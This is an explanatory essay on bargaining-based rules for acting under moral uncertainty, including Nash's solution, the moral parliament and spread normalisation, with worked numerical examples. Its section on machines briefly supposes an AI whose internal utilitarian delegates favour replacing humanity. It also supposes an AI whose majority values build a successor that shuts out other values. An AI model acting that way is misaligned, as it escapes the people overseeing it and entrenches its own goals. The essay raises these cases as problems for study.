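# Bargaining Among Possible Goals as a Decision Rule for an Agent

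## The problem of several possible goals, and the tools of bargaining theory

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory is correct. It differs from uncertainty about facts, since someone may know everything about farms and animal brains and still not know whether eating meat is wrong. Catholic theologians argued in the seventeenth century about how to act under moral uncertainty, and many moral philosophers returned to the question after 2000. One family of answers treats the candidate theories as if they were parties negotiating over what the agent does, each with influence proportional to the agent's confidence that it is correct.

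Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe Jane, who means to give away her fortune. She is torn between a moral theory on which the money should buy deworming pills for distant children and another on which it should support soup kitchens nearby. More thought has not settled the matter, and the money has to go somewhere. A few philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, hold that Jane ought to do what the true theory requires, whether or not she knows which theory that is. Most writers on the subject find this unhelpful because Jane doesn't know which theory is true, and they look for a rule that takes her uncertainty as its input.

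The agent can be a machine, as in *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026), which poses the problem for a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can reach either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin, but not both, and a rule-based ethics and a utilitarian one favor different choices. In the model, the probability assigned to each theory can also represent the share of a population that holds it, so the same mathematics applies to one agent's uncertainty and to disagreement within a group.

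Two quantities describe such an agent. Its credence in a theory is the probability it gives to that theory being right, and its credences sum to 1. The choiceworthiness of an option is a number for how good the option is according to one theory. These numbers come from how the theory ranks gambles. Suppose a theory ranks A above B and B above C, and ranks B equal to a gamble that yields A with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3. Then B lies seven tenths of the way from C to A, so A, B and C can be assigned the values 1, 0.7 and 0, or equally 100, 70 and 0, or 15, 12 and 5. Only the ratios between the gaps are meaningful. The zero and the unit can be chosen freely, which causes most of the difficulties in combining theories.

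### Following the most credible theory

The simplest rule is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence. It requires no numbers except the credences, so it appeals to anyone who doubts that different moral theories share a scale. But its verdicts depend on how one counts theories. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, on which she should kill, and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so under the rule she should kill. She then notices that her utilitarianism covers two slightly different doctrines and gives 30% to each. She should still kill according to both doctrines, but the theory that forbids killing now has the highest credence, so under the rule she should not kill.

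Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, answered that two theories count as one only if the agent is certain never to face a case where they disagree. This settles how to count theories but divides them very finely. An agent with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism (the view that benefits to the worse-off count for more) would have to follow utilitarianism even when it conflicts with all 98 versions. Gustafsson gave up the rule in 2022 for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* recounts that, over a series of choices, the rule can lead an agent to a sequence of actions that is worse in expectation than an available alternative according to every theory the agent takes seriously.

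The rule also ignores stakes. An agent with 51% credence that an action is trivially good and 49% credence that it is an atrocity will take the action. Choosing the option most likely to be right, by adding up credence across all the theories that approve of it, solves the counting problem but still ignores stakes. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' cases, Susan is evenly split on whether chimpanzee welfare matters. Option A is right if it does not matter and extremely wrong if it does; option C is the reverse; option B is slightly wrong either way. B seems to be the sensible hedge even though Susan is certain that it is wrong, but a rule that considers only which option each theory ranks first cannot select it.

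### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The most popular rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), counts the size of what is at stake as well as its probability. For each option a, the agent multiplies the choiceworthiness u of the option on each theory by its credence p in that theory, and adds:

p₁u₁(a) + p₂u₂(a) + …

It then takes the option with the highest total. If "extremely wrong" is −100 and "slightly wrong" is −5, Susan's options score −50, −5 and −50, and she takes B. Splitting a theory in two doesn't change the totals, because 0.3u + 0.3u = 0.6u. MacAskill and colleagues argue by analogy that people already use expected values when they are unsure about facts on any subject, so it would be arbitrary to use a different method when they are unsure about morality.

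The sum makes sense only if the −100 under one theory is the same size as the −100 under the other. Comparing the size of a difference on one theory's scale with that of a difference on another's is called an intertheoretic comparison, and it is hard to see what would make one true. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, but one saved life can't serve as their common unit, because the exchange rate depends on whose life one picks. Suppose a drug gives a patient nine more years, and the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length. The utilitarian gain is 9 at any age, while the prioritarian gain is 1 for a patient aged 16 (√25 − √16) and about 0.5 for a patient aged 64. Some philosophers conclude that intertheoretic comparisons are impossible. Others accept them where theories share some values,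 e.g. where one theory counts only welfare and another counts welfare and beauty, but this doesn't help to compare a utilitarian theory with a Kantian one.

Even with a common scale, MEC is open to fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence decides the choice because it claims enormous stakes. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive, roughly a billion for every human, and her credence in their sentience is not small enough to offset that number. She therefore gives nearly all her time and money to a cause she believes is almost certainly worthless. MEC breaks down altogether if a theory attaches infinite weight to something. A 1% credence that lying is infinitely wrong outweighs a 99% credence that a lie would save ten lives. An agent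 should probably also have some credence that not saving them is infinitely wrong, which leaves every option with an undefined score.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that expected-value reasoning about ordinary facts has the same problem, so it isn't a particular objection to MEC. That is fair, but it doesn't help Heiyau. Philosophers also disagree about whether fanaticism is always a mistake. The usual way to prevent it is to cap the scale of value, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a cap makes an agent extremely cautious near the top of the scale and extremely reckless near the bottom.

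### Spread normalisation

Spread normalisation is meant mainly to fix the lack of a common scale. Before averaging, the agent rescales the theories so that each has the same spread over some set of options. In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the range, the gap between the best and worst options available. The table applies this to an example from MacAskill and colleagues, with a credence of one half in each theory.

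| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 as written | Average | Theory 2 rescaled | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the agent chooses C only because Theory 2 uses larger numbers. Rescaling makes it choose B, which is nearly the best option on both theories.

Choosing which options to measure each theory's range over causes problems. If the agent rescales at every decision, the exchange rate between the same two theories keeps changing, and Andrew Sepielli has shown that the resulting series of choices can be worse, according to every theory, than an available alternative. Taking the range over all possible options avoids this, but it excludes classical utilitarianism, whose scale has no upper limit. It also brings back something close to fanaticism. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence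 in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a version of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. Equal ranges make one lie as bad as that act, so she may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. The same would be true if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

MacAskill and colleagues therefore give every theory the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its numbers from their mean. A theory that puts nearly every option at one of two extremes has a large variance for its range, so equalising variance shrinks the ban on lying to a more reasonable size. They argue that this gives equally credible theories "equal say". But the variance over infinitely many possible options depends on how much each region of options counts, and there is no obviously principled way to decide that.

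### The bargaining problem

Normalisation imposes a common unit on theories that may not have one. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, does not need a common unit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt start from the similarity between a divided mind and a divided group: in both, the parts conflict, but only the whole can act. A group can decide by voting, but bargaining theory keeps information that a ballot recording only rankings loses, such as that option B is seven tenths of the way from C to A in value.

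A bargaining problem consists of the outcomes open to several parties and a disagreement point, which is what each party is assumed to get if they reach no agreement. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the example of Bill and Jack, who own various small goods and can barter but have no money. If they fail to agree, each keeps what he has. Many trades would leave both better off, and they have to settle on one. Nash also let the parties agree on lotteries, such as a coin toss between two trades, which is worth the average of the two to each man. The available outcomes therefore form a solid shape without dents on a graph of Bill's gain against Jack's. The outer edge of that shape is the Pareto frontier, which contains the outcomes that cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off.

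*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) translates these terms for reinforcement learning, which trains artificial agents by reward. The outcomes become the combinations of reward that the agents can achieve, and the disagreement point becomes the reward each agent gets if cooperation fails, which designers usually leave implicit. This point is harder to specify for moral theories, because no fact determines what would happen if utilitarianism and Kantianism failed to agree. Whoever builds the model has to choose a disagreement point, such as the worst available result for each theory.

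### Nash's axioms and the weighted formula

Nash proposed four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, and found that only one settlement meets them all. The settlement should be efficient, so that no available outcome is better for both parties. It should not depend on the units or zero point used to measure either party's utility. If swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they should gain equally. The last condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would settle on some outcome, they should still settle on it when other outcomes become unavailable. Rival solutions often replace this last condition. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) did so in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, and reached a rule that gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

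The settlement that meets all four is the one with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. In Nash's barter example, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. To prove the result, we can choose units so that the outcome with the largest product is at (1, 1). No available outcome can then have gains that sum to more than 2, because a lottery giving a small chance of such an outcome, and otherwise (1, 1), would have a product above 1. The set of outcomes therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where gains sum to 2. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) remains the settlement when the unavailable points are removed.

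Symmetry is the wrong condition for moral theories, since an agent rarely finds two of them equally credible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted version, in which each theory's gain carries the agent's credence as an exponent. Among the options and lotteries that are no worse than the disagreement point d on any theory, the agent takes the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

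Rescaling one theory's numbers does not change the ranking of the options. If we multiply everything on Theory 2's scale by 1,000 and add 7, the 7 cancels because it appears in both u₂ and d₂, and the factor of 1,000 multiplies every option's product by the same amount, 1,000^p₂. The agent therefore needs no intertheoretic comparison. Splitting a theory into identical copies does not change the ranking either, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6, so the discovery that reversed Sophie's decision would not change this one.

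Nash's rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, whereas spread normalisation does not. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is choosing between cash transfers, leaflets promoting veganism and the eradication of a disease. These are worth 10, 20 and 15 on a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures, and 10, 0 and 9 on one that counts only humans. Both ranges are 10, and with equal credences eradication has the highest total, 24 against 20 for each of the others. Suppose a fourth application is added, for migraine research that injects rats with randomly chosen chemicals, worth −50 and 0. Although nobody would fund it, it stretches the all-species range from 10 to 70. Once the agent scales that theory's values down to a range of 10, cash transfers beat eradication by 11.4 to 11.1. Under Nash's rule the fourth application has no effect, provided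 that it does not also move the disagreement point. An advocate of MEC can get the same protection by measuring spread only along the Pareto frontier.

The weighted rule does require every theory to supply numbers of the kind described above. A Kantian theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden does not supply them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede they do not know how to remove this restriction, which also applies to MEC.

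### Three options and two theories

A small example, also from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, compares MEC with the Nash rule. Option A is worth 1 on Theory 1 and 0 on Theory 2, written (1, 0). Option B is worth (0.7, 0.7) and option C is worth (0, 1). Lotteries are available and the disagreement point is (0, 0). Both theories have the same range and variance over the three options, so normalisation would not change the numbers.

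Let p be the credence in Theory 1. Under MEC, A scores p, B scores 0.7 and C scores 1 − p, so B wins whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.7. For the Nash rule, first take the stretch of frontier from B to A, which consists of lotteries between the two. Each gain of 0.3 on Theory 1 lowers the Theory 2 score by 0.7, so u₂ = (7/3)(1 − u₁). The product u₁^p × u₂^(1−p) would be largest at u₁ = p, but u₁ is at least 0.7 on this stretch, so B is the best point on it for any p up to 0.7. By the mirror-image calculation, B is the best point on the stretch from B to C for any p down to 0.3. The Nash rule therefore agrees with MEC in choosing B when p is between 0.3 and 0.7.

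| Credence in Theory 1 | MEC | Nash rule | Worth of the Nash choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B | B | (0.70, 0.70) |
| 0.8 | A | A with probability 1/3, otherwise B | (0.80, 0.47) |
| 0.9 | A | A with probability 2/3, otherwise B | (0.90, 0.23) |
| 0.99 | A | A with probability 29/30, otherwise B | (0.99, 0.02) |

When credence in Theory 1 rises above 0.7, MEC and the Nash rule choose differently. MEC chooses A outright, which gives Theory 2 nothing even though the agent may still have a fifth or more of its credence in it. The Nash rule cannot choose A outright, because A gives Theory 2 no gain and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Instead, the agent runs an actual lottery in which the probability of A rises gradually with credence in Theory 1. At a credence of 0.8, the agent ends up with A one time in three.

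Finally, suppose Theory 2 used units a thousand times smaller, so that B is worth 700 and C is worth 1,000. At a credence of 0.99 in Theory 1, MEC without normalisation gives A a score of 0.99, B about 7.7 and C 10. The agent therefore chooses C, the worst option under Theory 1, even though it is almost certain that Theory 1 is true. Under the Nash rule, the agent still chooses the same lottery, which gives A with probability 29/30.

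## The moral parliament: delegates who negotiate and then vote

The Nash rule calculates a settlement from the theories' numbers, while an older proposal has the agent imagine the negotiation. In the blog post *Moral Uncertainty – Towards a Solution?*, Nick Bostrom (2009) described this idea, which he was developing with Toby Ord. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in numbers proportional to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Bostrom called this a metaphor, and wrote that he and Ord did not think it "literally and exactly correct".

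His example is a person with 10% credence in total utilitarianism, which says the best act is the one that adds most to total happiness, and 90% in egoism. Most of the parliament's decisions would serve the person's own satisfaction. But the utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on nearly everything else to get their way on the few issues they consider most important. The person might then donate part of their income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and otherwise live selfishly. Someone who followed only the most credible theory would donate nothing.

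*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) made the proposal more specific. An agent whose credences are whole percentages can picture a hundred delegates, one for each percentage point of credence. The agent puts one or more decisions before them as motions. The delegates then negotiate, and can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Afterwards each delegate casts one vote on each motion, and every option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting. They leave the choice of motions to common sense, and say the agent should convene the parliament when the moral stakes are significant and the options are fairly clear.

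Splitting a theory into versions that agree makes no difference here, just as under MEC and the Nash rule. A theory can't gain influence by assigning enormous stakes to a choice, because its number of seats depends only on the agent's credence in it, and its delegates can only decide where to use their votes.

### Why a majority would compromise

Under majority voting, 60 delegates who agree can ignore the other 40. Under proportional chances voting, the 40 can give their favorite option a 40% chance of winning, so the 60 have something to gain from a deal. *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) gives a similar example with a human committee. Six members favor option A, four favor B, and all ten consider C almost as good as their favorite. Suppose C is worth 0.9 to everyone, on a scale where a member's own favorite is worth 1 and the other side's favorite 0. Without a deal,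 the lottery is worth 0.6 to each of the six and 0.4 to each of the four, so all ten do better by agreeing on C.

A larger majority has less reason to compromise. If nine members favor A and one favors B, the lottery is already worth 0.9 to the nine, so they would accept only a compromise worth more than that. The incentive to compromise does not change suddenly at 50%, however, and even a 99% majority would gain by removing its 1% risk of losing if the concession required were small enough.

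This only works if the delegates can make binding promises. Suppose all ten committee members have agreed on C, and one of the six secretly votes for A instead. The result is C with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.1, which is worth 0.91 to the defector instead of 0.9. Every member has the same incentive to defect, and if they all do, they are back to the lottery they wanted to avoid. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, point out that drawing a ballot at random gives voters no incentive to choose a compromise, even if it is everybody's second choice. Newberry and Ord have the delegates make deals before they vote, but don't explain what makes the delegates keep their word.

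A voting rule can build the promise into the ballot. In Heitzig and Simmons' rule for committees, each voter names both a consensus option and a favorite. If everyone names the same consensus option, it wins. Otherwise, the favorite on a randomly drawn ballot wins. A member who abandons C now brings back the whole lottery, and so no longer gains by defecting. However, a single holdout can block any compromise, at least in the basic version of the rule.

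### The pretended lottery

Proportional chances voting can produce a result that almost nobody wanted, since an option with one vote out of a hundred wins one time in a hundred. To avoid this, Bostrom has the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the agent actually takes the option with the most votes. Newberry and Ord do the same. This preserves the delegates' incentive to compromise without making the agent gamble.

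This may change a large share of decisions. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions under several voting methods, including two lottery methods they chose for rewarding compromise. On average, the most likely option had about a 53% chance of winning under one lottery method and 65% under the other. If negotiations in a moral parliament went similarly, the delegates would often expect a very uncertain outcome where the agent sees a clear winner.

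Newberry and Ord admit that the members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception. They answer that the delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so we can stipulate what they know. This seems coherent, since an agent can work out what people with a given false belief would do. The difficulty is that the delegates choose their votes to suit a lottery, and the agent then counts those votes under a different rule.

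Minorities therefore lose their protection whenever no compromise is available. With two options and delegates split 51 to 49, the majority always wins. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong that tried to formalize the parliament, gave a troubling example. Option A is vastly worse than option B on one theory, but a tiny bit better on another theory that is slightly more probable. If this is the only decision the agent will ever face, the delegates have nothing to trade, and A wins. A real lottery would give B nearly an even chance.

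### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliament with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, which she enjoys in that order. She divides her credence among four views. On Human Welfare, only the welfare of humans counts. On Vertebrate Welfare, pigs count as well but clams hardly matter. On Animal Welfare, all animals count. No Pork is an absolute ban on eating pork.

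| Option | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Total credence that it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible | 50% |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible | 30% |

If Kira follows her most credible theory, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine. MEC needs numbers that aren't in the example, but Newberry and Ord think it would probably select the curry, because ordering either of the other dishes is seriously wrong according to some of the theories, and the curry gives Kira only slightly less pleasure. They expect her parliament to choose the curry as well. Sixty delegates want to draw votes away from the pork pie, the ten from Animal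 Welfare also want to draw them away from the linguine, and nobody objects strongly to the curry.

I̶t̶ is doubtful that the negotiation would go this way.

Kira enjoys the curry least, so it ranks last on Human Welfare. If dinner is the only motion, the 40 Human Welfare delegates lose from any deal that moves votes to the curry from another dish. They would accept such a deal only in return for votes on another motion that matters more to them. Calling their objection mild means comparing their stakes with those of another theory, and the parliament is supposed to work without such comparisons. The 30 Vertebrate Welfare delegates also have a reason to keep supporting the linguine, since Kira prefers it to the curry and their theory gives clams little weight.

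Pretending that the vote is a lottery can make the result worse. The No Pork delegates regard linguine and curry as equally permissible, so they lose nothing by voting for the curry if the Animal Welfare delegates ask them to. The vote is then 40 for pork pie, 30 for linguine and 30 for curry. In a real lottery, the pork pie would lose three times out of five. But because Kira takes the option with the most votes, she eats the pork pie, which 60 of her 100 delegates consider wrong. If those 60 had known how she would count the votes, they would have had strong reason to unite behind one of the other dishes.

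### Straight lines and compromise options

Newberry and Ord also argue that MEC rarely selects compromises. Suppose we plot each option's choiceworthiness on Theory 1 against its choiceworthiness on Theory 2. Because MEC takes a weighted sum, the points it ranks as equally good form a straight line, whose slope depends on the agent's credences and on the exchange rate between the theories. To find MEC's choice, we slide this line in from the top right corner until it touches an option. If option A is excellent on Theory 1 and barely acceptable on Theory 2, and option B is the reverse, the line usually touches A or B before it reaches anything in between.

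For example, let A be worth 10 on Theory 1 and 1 on Theory 2, let B be worth 1 and 10, and let a compromise C be worth 6 on both. If the two scales are comparable as they stand, MEC selects C only when the credence in Theory 1 is between about 44% and 56%. If C is worth only 5 on both, MEC never selects it, because A and B each score 5.5 at equal credences and one of them scores more at any other credence. Changing the exchange rate between the scales doesn't change this result, because C lies below the straight line joining A and B.

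The parliament can do better when C is worth 6. Suppose Theory 1 has 70 delegates and Theory 2 has 30. Without a deal, they cast 70 votes for A and 30 for B. Suppose instead that two delegates, one from each side, agree to vote for C. Each ballot has the same chance of deciding the lottery, so we can add up what the two ballots are worth. One vote for A and one for B are worth 11 to each theory, while two votes for C are worth 12. All 30 of Theory 2's delegates can find a partner, which gives C 60 votes and leaves A with 40. The agent takes C, whereas under MEC it would take A, by 7.3 to 6. If delegates always trade one for one, C wins whenever each theory has more than a quarter of the seats.

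Newberry and Ord also suggest that some parliaments could select options below the line from A to B, which MEC can never do. Their own voting method gives the delegates no reason to agree on such an option. When C is worth 5, two votes for C are worth 10 to each theory, less than the 11 the delegates already have. Both theories would do better with a coin toss between A and B. Delegates might still accept C if their theories were averse to risk, but then the numbers would no longer measure how the theories rank gambles.

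### The voting cycle

Newberry and Ord concede that the parliament inherits a major theoretical defect from voting. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to three theories that rank three options as follows.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

If only A and B are available, A wins two to one, with the delegates of Theories 1 and 3 voting for it. The delegates have no third option to compromise on and no other motion on which to trade votes. By the same reasoning, B beats C and C beats A. An agent that has A would therefore exchange it for C, then C for B, and then B for A. It could pay a small fee for each exchange and end up where it started. This can't happen under MEC with a fixed scale for each theory, because every option has a single score.

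The agent could avoid such cycles by settling all the decisions of its life in one session, but it could not practically work out what the delegates would agree to. Newberry and Ord add that this defect may be nearly unavoidable for any approach that avoids fanaticism. They cite a 2013 result by Nick Beckstead that, under uncertainty about facts, every approach is either reckless in pursuit of tiny chances of huge gains, excessively timid, or liable to inconsistent rankings of this kind. If that carries over to moral uncertainty, the cycle is not a decisive reason to prefer MEC, which is reckless in Beckstead's sense.

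### Whether a machine could run the parliament

Some writers have proposed the parliament as a way to guide AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggests that an AI agent could simulate delegates for utilitarianism, Kantianism and virtue ethics in a ratio of 40 to 30 to 30. The utilitarian delegates might want the AI to replace humanity, which the Kantian delegates would firmly oppose. The paper acknowledges that such a parliament wouldn't guarantee that an AI benefits people.

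Assigning the seats and counting the votes are easy to program, but the negotiation is much harder because Newberry and Ord provide no model of it. They don't specify who makes the first offer or how the delegates divide the gains from a deal, and these details can determine the outcome. Take the earlier example with C worth 6, but give 75 seats to Theory 1 and 25 to Theory 2. Suppose all 25 of Theory 2's delegates offer to vote for C if enough of Theory 1's join them. Both theories gain if 21 to 31 of Theory 1's delegates do so. C then gets 46 to 56 votes and A gets the rest, so the agent's choice depends on which side bargains harder.

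Bostrom acknowledged these gaps in a comment that *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reproduces. He wrote that he and Ord had no rule for setting the agenda, and that they wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates but had not fully specified what that meant. Without such a ban, a delegation could threaten to vote for something terrible that it doesn't even want in order to win concessions from the others. Several contributors to the discussion suggested replacing the negotiation with a formula such as Nash's. That would make the result determinate, but the agent would then be using a bargaining solution and would no longer need delegates or votes.

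Another contributor reported a problem that two workshops in Boston had worked on. If an AI with a parliament of values designs a more powerful successor, a majority of the delegates could vote to build one that represents only their own values, shutting out the minority for good. The delegates might all agree in advance not to do this, but some would probably refuse if they expected a chance to exclude their opponents first. The workshop participants found no voting system that reliably prevented the majority from doing this. A special rule for building successors would need a definition of "successor" without loopholes, which is also difficult to write.

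Language models could play the delegates and negotiate in plain words, without a formal model of bargaining. But in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of identical language-model agents reached more utilitarian judgments after discussing moral questions than the same agents did alone. The cause differed from model to model and mostly did not match the explanations for a similar shift in human groups. The agents did not represent rival theories, so the result may not carry over to a moral parliament. If it does, utilitarianism would have more influence than its share of the seats, and an agent's credences would no longer determine how much each theory counts.

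### Other rules as parliaments, and the software

Newberry and Ord describe the rival rules as parliaments with different procedures. Following the most credible theory amounts to giving the largest party absolute power. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible is approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option they find acceptable, with a ban on deals and tactical votes. MEC is range voting under the same ban. Each delegate scores every option, and the highest total wins. The method of intertheoretic comparison becomes a rule for filling in ballots, such as requiring delegates to report honest scores on a common scale or, as Lockhart proposed, to all use the same range.

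Newberry and Ord recognize that the parliament could seem empty, since almost any rule might count as a version of it. They value the comparison because it lets philosophers draw on what political theorists know about voting. Their preferred version differs from the others mainly because it includes negotiation, which they leave unspecified.

Existing software also leaves out free negotiation. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, offers a Moral Parliament Tool for dividing a charitable budget. The user gives seats to worldviews, each a set of numerical weights for things like the welfare of different species, the interests of future people and the avoidance of risk. The tool also describes 19 hypothetical projects by the size of their effects and by who or what benefits. From these numbers it calculates how good each project is on each worldview, then applies the aggregation rule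 the user selects.

*Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, lists eight rules in a later version, and proportional chances voting is not one of them. The first is MEC, the second follows the most popular worldview, and the third, maximin, makes the least satisfied worldview as satisfied as possible. Three more are voting methods: approval voting, ranked-choice voting and the Borda count, which awards points for higher rankings. The last two are a "moral marketplace", where each worldview spends its own share of the budget, and a form of Nash bargaining that starts from those shares and looks for improvements.

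The choice of rule makes a large difference. Rethink Priorities filled a parliament using a survey of effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their time and money). About two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of some kind, and the parliament chose among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and preventing global catastrophes. Clatterbuck and colleagues gave six worldviews, including a utilitarian and a libertarian one, the same number of seats and had them divide a COVID-19 grant among five projects.

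| Rule | Charitable budget | COVID-19 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular worldview | Prevention of global catastrophes | No result, because all six worldviews tie |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI risk | Everything to vaccine research |
| Approval voting | Spread across several causes | Vaccine outreach and vaccine research only |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread of all | Spread widely, with nothing for enforcing mask mandates |

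Ranked-choice voting gave the whole charitable budget to shrimp welfare. For the COVID-19 grant, the Borda count selected vaccine outreach, which every worldview ranked fairly high, while maximin divided the money almost evenly. So two users with the same credences and the same beliefs about the projects could fund very different things if they chose different rules.

The outcome also depends on factual assumptions. In another test, Rethink Priorities gave all the worldviews equal seats and evaluated a project to raise public awareness of existential threats. The project did poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When the researchers assumed its effects were ten times as large, MEC and Nash bargaining favored it, but approval voting still did not.

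The tool also has trouble with theories that contain absolute prohibitions. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that it adds up a project's good and bad features, so a large enough benefit can outweigh a violation of someone's rights. It would likewise treat Kira's ban on pork as a strong dislike of pork.

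## Nash bargaining among moral theories, and the choice of disagreement point

Newberry and Ord left readers to imagine how their delegates would negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the delegates and the voting with the weighted Nash formula, which determines the outcome in a single step. Their model needs a list of moral theories, a scale of choiceworthiness for each, the agent's credences, the available options (including lotteries between them), and a disagreement point. Each theory's scale must be bounded over the options, so no option can count as infinitely wrong. The model also excludes theories that judge a gamble only by its worst outcome.

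Everything in the model except the disagreement point describes the agent or its situation. The agent has to choose that point itself, and the formula measures every gain relative to it.

The choice of disagreement point matters for two reasons. An option is eligible only if every theory ranks it at least as high as that point. And a theory that would do well without an agreement has a strong bargaining position, much as a worker with a good outside offer can hold out for higher wages.

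### Candidate disagreement points

No fact determines what moral theories would get without an agreement, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt look for a disagreement point that makes the resulting rule satisfactory. They list several candidates without settling on one.

At the anti-utopia point, each theory gets the worst it could get from the available options. The agent can take the worst over all its options, or only over those on the Pareto frontier. The agent may be unable to bring this point about. If the only options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to two theories, the anti-utopia point is (0, 0), and no option or lottery is that bad for both.

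The random dictator point is a lottery that selects one theory, with probability equal to the agent's credence in it, and implements that theory's top-ranked option. This point is not well defined when two options tie for best under one theory but another theory ranks them differently. For example, linguine and curry tie under Kira's ban on pork, but not under her Animal Welfare theory.

The disagreement point can also be set without using the theories' rankings. It might be the outcome of doing nothing, or of doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

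Hänni and Popper (2023) observe in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* that the approach gives a range of solutions until someone specifies the disagreement point. Choosing the point by its results also looks somewhat circular, because an agent uses the rule when it doesn't know which moral advice to trust, but whoever chooses the point must already have a view about which advice is satisfactory. Kaczmarek and colleagues try to avoid this circularity by deriving the point from the idea that each theory owns a share of the agent's resources.

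### Two options and a weighted lottery

Suppose an agent has two options, A and B. Theory 1 favors A and Theory 2 favors B. Since the Nash formula ignores units and zero points, we can set each theory's favorite at 1 and the other option at 0. A lottery that gives A with probability x is then worth x on Theory 1 and 1 − x on Theory 2. If the agent has credence p in Theory 1 and uses the anti-utopia point, (0, 0), it maximises

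x^p × (1 − x)^(1−p)

The same x maximises the logarithm of this product, p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x), which peaks where p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), so x = p. Each theory's preferred option is therefore chosen with probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this for any two theories that disagree about two options. Using the random dictator point as the disagreement point gives the same lottery, because that point is already on the frontier, where the theories cannot both gain.

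The probabilities in this lottery don't depend on how much is at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is morally on a par with cannibalism. If eating meat is fine, she only slightly prefers it to vegetarian food. They think it might well be appropriate for her to abstain. But if the two meals are her only options, the Nash rule with the anti-utopia point has her eat meat with probability 0.6. That probability would be the same if eating meat were only mildly wrong according to the second theory.

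A gap between two options has no size until it is compared with another gap. MEC compares it with a gap on another theory's scale. The Nash rule compares gaps only within a theory, which requires at least three options. An agent with equal credences and the options (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) chooses the middle one because each theory scores it much closer to its best option than to its worst. The agent can also create more options by bargaining over several decisions together, but its choice then depends on how it groups the decisions.

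Taking the likeliest outcome of the lottery instead, as Newberry and Ord do in their parliament, ignores stakes as well.

### How far the answer moves

Keep the same two options, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), but put the disagreement point at (d₁, d₂). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt solve this case by extending the line through A and B in both directions, until each end gives one theory exactly its disagreement value. They find the credence-weighted lottery between the two ends, and take the available point closest to it. For these two options, the probability of A comes to

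x = d₁ + p(1 − d₁ − d₂)

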